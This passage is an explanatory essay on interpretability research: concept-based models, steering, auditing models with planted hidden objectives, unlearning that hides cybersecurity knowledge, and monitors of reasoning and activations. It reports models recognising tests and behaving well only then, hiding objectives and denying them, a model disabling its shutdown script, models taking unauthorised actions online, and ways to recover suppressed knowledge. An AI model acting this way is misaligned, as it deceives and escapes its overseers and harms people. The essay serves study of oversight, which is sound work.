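All of these methods work on models that nobody designed to be readable. Guide Labs instead trained Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, to use named concepts from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) is the company's account of the model.

The company used software to extract hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents, then merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. It trained a model that labelled each passage in over a trillion tokens of text with the concepts that appear in it. Steerling then learned to predict both the text and these labels. It fills in hidden tokens block by block instead of always writing the next one.

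Just before the final step, a *concept module* rewrites the model's vector as a sum of concept directions $\mathbf{e}_i$, each multiplied by an activation $c_i$, plus a remainder for whatever the named concepts don't cover. The logit of token $y$ is then

$$\ell_y = \sum_i c_i\,(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_y) + \text{remainder}_y$$

where $\mathbf{w}_y$ is the direction that scores the token. If patience has an activation of 0.5 and its direction scores 4 for "warmed", it contributes exactly 2 to that logit, and setting its activation to zero takes exactly 2 away. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can't promise this, because the model never had to use its features. The exactness covers only the last step, however. The layers before it are an ordinary network, and the formula doesn't explain why they gave patience an activation of 0.5.

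In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) reports Guide Labs' own test of adding concepts, which covered 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised a judge model's score for the concept from 0.015 to 0.783, and the text kept 84% of its original quality score. The test compared steering with the unsteered model, so it doesn't show whether a prompt or fine-tuning would have done better. Nguyen credits the linear design for this control, but according to *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), adding a concept to Steerling means inserting its direction into early layers, and the effect then passes through the ordinary part of the network before it reaches the readable part.

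Madsen and colleagues reported that the concept module made up only 4% of the model's parameters, and that the performance loss it caused stayed small and constant as they increased computing power. Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models differ from Steerling in training as well as design, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of readability alone.

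Other drawbacks are harder to quantify. A developer has to label an enormous amount of text and train from scratch, so the method can't help with a model she already has. She also has to choose the concepts in advance. *The Standard Interpretable Model* points out that a model restricted to named concepts loses expressive power, because those concepts rarely cover everything a task requires. Steerling's remainder avoids that loss by letting part of the prediction bypass the named concepts. Guide Labs reports that larger models send more of the prediction through named concepts, but the remainder can still contain patterns that nobody named.

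*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes an outside attempt to correct medical errors in Steerling by overwriting its concept activations. The paper also applied other internal methods to an ordinary Qwen model, and concluded that such methods can't correct a language model's errors even when its internal representations are nearly perfect.

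## Checking from the inside what training has done

Readings of a model's internals may help a developer check a correction even when they don't help her make it. Suppose she has trained a model on examples of patient diners and wants to know whether it now tells people to pay wrong bills. She asks it 200 questions about billing mistakes, and every answer is sensible. The training may not have had this side effect, or her questions may have failed to reveal it.

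### How a model can pass a test and still misbehave

The model may have recognised the questions as a test. Suppose it gives bad advice at a rate $r$ when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $a$ of the tests, she measures the rate

$$m = (1-a)\,r$$

When $a$ is 1, $m$ is zero whatever $r$ is, so her 200 good answers are weak evidence about $r$ unless she knows something about $a$. Asking more questions of the same kind won't help.

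The model may also reason without writing its reasoning down. Many models produce a *chain of thought*, working notes that come before the final answer, and developers read these notes for signs of trouble. Lindsey gives two reasons to rely on the notes less than before. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A plan to cheat could then exist only in the activations, where someone reading the text won't see it.

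*Unlearning*, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge, such as how to attack computer networks, raises a similar problem. A model that fails an exam on the subject afterwards may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have stopped giving the right answers.

A test can make training look more successful than it was even when the model conceals nothing. Lindsey reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, so a test that resembles the training can miss how little has changed elsewhere.

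### Making a model less aware of a test

In 2025, Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that its rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, according to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. The model had become much better at detecting tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it detected one.

Lindsey's team corrected for this with about the simplest steering vector possible, as *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes. The researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one telling it that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. When they subtracted that difference during the alignment tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

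The vector only partly stopped Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests, so 8% may be too low. If the model still recognised half of them, the formula gives $r = 0.08/0.5$, or 16%. The figure may also be too high, because the two prompts may differ in other ways and steering may impair the model's judgement. The 8% is therefore better evidence that the 0% was misleading than of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use.

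Nanda concludes that this crude method worked where ambitious reverse-engineering had contributed nothing. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple vector, though researchers had put considerable effort into them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts. His team had seen much the same in its own work, where it predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar text and was mostly wrong. Autoencoders were, however, good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of.

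This check required naming the suspected problem and knowing roughly where to intervene, but not understanding how the model recognises a test. The developer of patient diners could make a vector for "this is a test" without much trouble, but she could not use this method to check for a side effect she had never imagined.

### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) studied that harder situation in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. One team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models and not to admit doing so. Other teams then investigated the model without knowing what the first team had done.

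Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who took part, explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* how the team planted the objective. They trained the model on made-up documents about an AI that panders to reward models, then trained it directly on only some of the traits the documents described. The model also picked up the other traits, much as the persona selection model would predict.

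Three of the four investigating teams found the objective. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind attributes their success largely to samples of the training data, noting that the team without the data failed. But that team also had no access to the model's internals and could only send prompts and read the answers. The experiment is therefore some evidence that prompts alone may not be enough, but it can't show how much the internals contributed, even though a sparse autoencoder was among the tools that helped.

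An auditor can check what training has done by reading the training data, without interpreting activations. This suits a company auditing its own model better than an outsider, who usually can't get the data. Reading the data can also miss a learned trait. An auditor would have found no sign of a love of cats in the lists of random numbers that passed it from one model to another.

### An auditor with three sets of tools

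Shone and Dunlap's November 2026 study of neurons does more to separate these kinds of evidence. They selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, and used them without further training. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and generally identified harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages.

The researchers also tested whether neurons help an auditor, as described in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). They collected 68 low-rank adapters, 63 from public sources. Of the resulting models, 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as stating planted falsehoods or exploiting flaws in a reward, and 10 were clean. One group of models, named after the party game Taboo, hinted at a secret word but never said it, and denied it when somebody guessed correctly.

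Claude Opus 5.5 was the auditor. It had no information about how the models were trained, and it audited each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools, making 174 audits per set.

| What the auditor could use | Correct findings |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs, and a push along the direction in which fine-tuning had changed the model most | 61% |
| Both of these, and readings of neurons | 75% |

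The push added 21 points, and nobody has to know what the direction stands for to use it. Neurons, which come with readable descriptions, added another 14. Access to the internals therefore seems to have helped at least as much as understanding them, although the neurons might have supplied some of those 21 points if the auditor had received them first.

One of the models brought up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. The audit prompts never mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. An auditor limited to outputs has to guess the trigger from an enormous number of possibilities, as with the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

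Shone and Dunlap think examining neurons helps because fine-tuning reuses functions that the neurons already had after pre-training. If so, an auditor can recognise a new behaviour from the older functions it uses, which fits Cammarata's view that most neurons have a function people can understand.

The percentages cover only models with something hidden in them, so they don't measure how often the auditor would report a false finding in a model without anything hidden. Another instance of Claude Opus 5.5 checked each finding against a description of the training. Outside an experiment no such description exists, so someone would have to confirm the finding another way.

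### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

Audits like these rely on *model organisms*, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault so that they know what the audit should find. *The Model Organism Lottery* raises the problem that models trained for such tests may be unusually easy to interpret.

Suppose fine-tuning plants a fault that shifts a model's activations by (2, 0) and changes nothing else. An auditor who compares the activations before and after finds a single direction, which is the direction of the fault. Now suppose the same fault arises during ordinary post-training, which also shifts the activations by (3, 9) for unrelated reasons. The total shift is (5, 9), about 61 degrees away from the direction of the fault. Steering the model along this total shift would mostly amplify the unrelated changes.

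In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team similarly warns that some settings, including constructed model organisms, are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't carry over to the strongest models. The team holds such projects to a higher standard rather than rejecting them.

Hubinger defends model organisms by arguing that researchers can measure their own success only when they already know the right answer. He also suspects that, once models produce work too sophisticated for people to check, the best evidence that a training procedure is safe will come from trying it on model organisms first. That plan makes it more important to know whether planted faults are easier to find than natural ones. If they are, the auditor's 75% is closer to an upper limit for real audits than to a forecast of their results.

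### Knowledge that unlearning hides

The same neuron study examined 23 models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The usual test, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the model answers with a letter. Some of the 23 models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

Shone and Dunlap also tried a version without letters, in which they compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. In a made-up example, a model gives each letter a probability of 25%, but gives the text of the right answer a probability of 0.020 and the other three texts 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002. The exam score would suggest that the model doesn't know the answer, even though it gives the right text four times the probability of the next most likely one.

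In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still came first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

That conclusion doesn't require reading activations, because anybody who can see a model's output probabilities could have scored the exam this way. According to 凤凰网, Deeb and Roger reached a similar result in 2024 without examining the models' internals. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models should have lost, then asked about other facts that nobody could infer from those. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning.

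Examining the neurons did help show how the hiding works. With four of the methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR), the right answer appears to form partway through the layers, and the last layers then suppress it. These methods raised the activation of neurons that are active on all kinds of text to 3 to 50 times the usual level, or hundreds of times with TAR. Other methods cause text about cybersecurity to disrupt the model's computation. The models that looked most successful on the usual exam were in this second group.

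Small changes to the models were enough to recover answers that unlearning had suppressed. In several models, the researchers restored a few dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, which brought some of these answers back to first place. Two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Removing only that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer came first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

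When the researchers instead directly disrupted the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American author. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, removing the right answer required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. These neurons also serve other facts. For example, the same neuron adds "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel author, so disabling it to remove knowledge of hacking would also affect answers about the Bible. Barez and colleagues had said that removing one piece of knowledge may require locating it first, but these results suggest that locating it may not be enough.

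A block on dangerous answers is still somewhat useful to a company that runs its own model, because most users can't reset neurons. It is much less useful in a model with public weights, which anybody can fine-tune.

### Explaining misbehaviour after the fact

In 2026 Anthropic also had to explain misbehaviour that nobody had planted. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected a test environment to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

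In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in documents about earlier models. These terms name patterns in the models' conduct but don't explain why a model reasons that way, and Anthropic writes that lasting progress also requires understanding how such misalignment arises.

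According to Lindsey, investigations like these often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove the decision. His team has put substantial work into them. *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Sina, describes how researchers change the context, run the model again, examine its activations and look for the parts of the network that matter. AI research agents have made early progress in finding some of the components involved in misaligned behaviour.

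The right remedy for a model's bad behavior depends on its cause. Nanda imagines a company that catches a model putting a serious security hole into important monitoring code. The model may only have been confused, and he doubts that anybody will respond properly without a rigorous case for what happened and why.

His own team found such a case. Researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, solve math problems one at a time, and told it partway through that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it couldn't reconcile the shutdown with the instruction to finish the problems, although the behavior looks like self-preservation. When the researchers wrote that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they didn't need to examine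 its activations to find this out.

In October, the UK institute reported results from replaying a scenario with a changed prompt to Claude Mythos 5. The model attacked just as often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Confusion about whether the target was real therefore can't fully explain the attacks. The replay didn't establish the actual cause, and investigators hope to answer this sort of question by examining models' internals.

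### How much understanding is enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for ambitious interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025. He argued that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years and that people shouldn't deploy it while ignorant of how it works. His goal was to have, by 2027, something like a brain scan that could reliably detect most of a model's problems. Such a scan would be useful for a case like the model with the 2027 trigger, because the behaviour was absent from every output the auditor saw, but what would produce it was already in the weights.

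Nanda doubts that anyone can build a scan of that quality. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. These doubts about feasibility do not weaken Amodei's reasons for wanting the scan.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in late 2025 that it was turning to pragmatic work, partly because such work gives researchers better feedback. The team had spent the first half of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, and afterwards felt that it had learned little about whether they were useful. It made faster progress once it tested the autoencoders on specific tasks and compared them with simpler methods. It now recommends that researchers choose a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on today's models that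 stands in for their ultimate goal, and try prompts, probes and steering vectors before anything more elaborate.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this standard will gradually displace work aimed at understanding. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, yet people judge it against methods that use only outputs and don't require that effort. The projects that survive are those that beat the benchmark, whether or not they explained anything. A commenter on the announcement made a related point about planning, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them.

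The pragmatists concede that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though they disagree among themselves about how many. But they point out that a proxy task can measure understanding itself, as the auditing game does, or as testing a prediction that could turn out false does. That seems a good answer to the objection that measurement drives out understanding, since an explanation that supports no testable prediction would be of little use for checking a model. It is a weaker answer to the point about Newton, because a theory can take many years to yield its first useful prediction.

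Hubinger worries about relying on behaviour to judge whether models are aligned. He considers current models fairly well aligned, and the bad behaviour seen so far has been easy to detect because models wrote down their bad reasons or misbehaved openly in invented scenarios. He expects detection to get harder, partly because the characters that training favours depend on how capable the model is. A weak model can't play a superintelligent AI convincingly, so rewarding good results favours simpler characters, including the melodramatic villains of fiction. A stronger model can play a superintelligence well, and if that character were misaligned, it would be much better at hiding its misalignment.

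He worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, because these reward a model for gaining resources and influence. He argues that a model trained this way may acquire long-term goals of its own, which would give it a reason to behave well in training so as to keep them. Training that judges only results would then no longer correct those goals. The two-weight soup model makes this last step plausible, since two versions that gave the same answers received the same corrections and stayed different.

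Hubinger therefore wants oversight of what models compute as well as what they do. He argues that stronger models will get better at acting aligned in tests, but that there is no similar reason for it to become harder to detect that they are thinking about the test.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* questioned that asymmetry. Some early evidence suggests that models are getting better at manipulating their own internal states, and if developers train on a reading of those states, the model may learn to evade it. The commenter suggested using some readings only for tests, never for training. This makes evasion less likely, but if developers keep changing their training until the model passes the held-back test, they are still selecting for models that pass it, only more slowly.

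Another commenter rejected the premise that alignment has to work the first time, arguing that developers can learn from a misaligned model, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge, as long as no single new model gains a decisive advantage. Hubinger replied that the present effort is working but that he expects the problem to get substantially harder.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main method of training on people's ratings. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that better graders and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. That includes both interpretability and training on behaviour, so his view is an argument against relying on either alone.

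He hopes that AI systems will work out the solution themselves. Automated researchers have already reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, which supports this hope. But those agents got feedback on whether they had succeeded from benchmarks and a judge model. They would have no reliable feedback where people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and Christiano and Hubinger both worry about this situation.

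Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 puts Anthropic's interpretability team closer to Google DeepMind's position than to Amodei's original ambition, though it keeps basic research on how models think and generalise. His best argument is that a complete account in ten years would come too late, because text-based monitoring is already getting less reliable and companies already have real incidents to explain. The reply about Newton applies here too, since a team that plans 6 to 18 months ahead may neglect the theory that would have made its monitors dependable.

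Those monitors aren't dependable yet. According to 新浪网, Anthropic doesn't consider methods that inspect activations reliable enough to be a main line of defence, but finds that they can catch problems that other monitors miss. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's text misses 20% of bad actions and one that reads its activations misses 40%. If the misses are independent, both fail together in only

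$$0.2 \times 0.4 = 8\%$$

of cases, so the worse monitor more than halves the number of bad actions that get through. If every action that fools the first also fools the second, the figure stays at 20%, and reading the activations has added nothing. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers need examples of misbehaviour that leave no sign in the text. Hubinger proposes that they build models with faults of exactly that kind.
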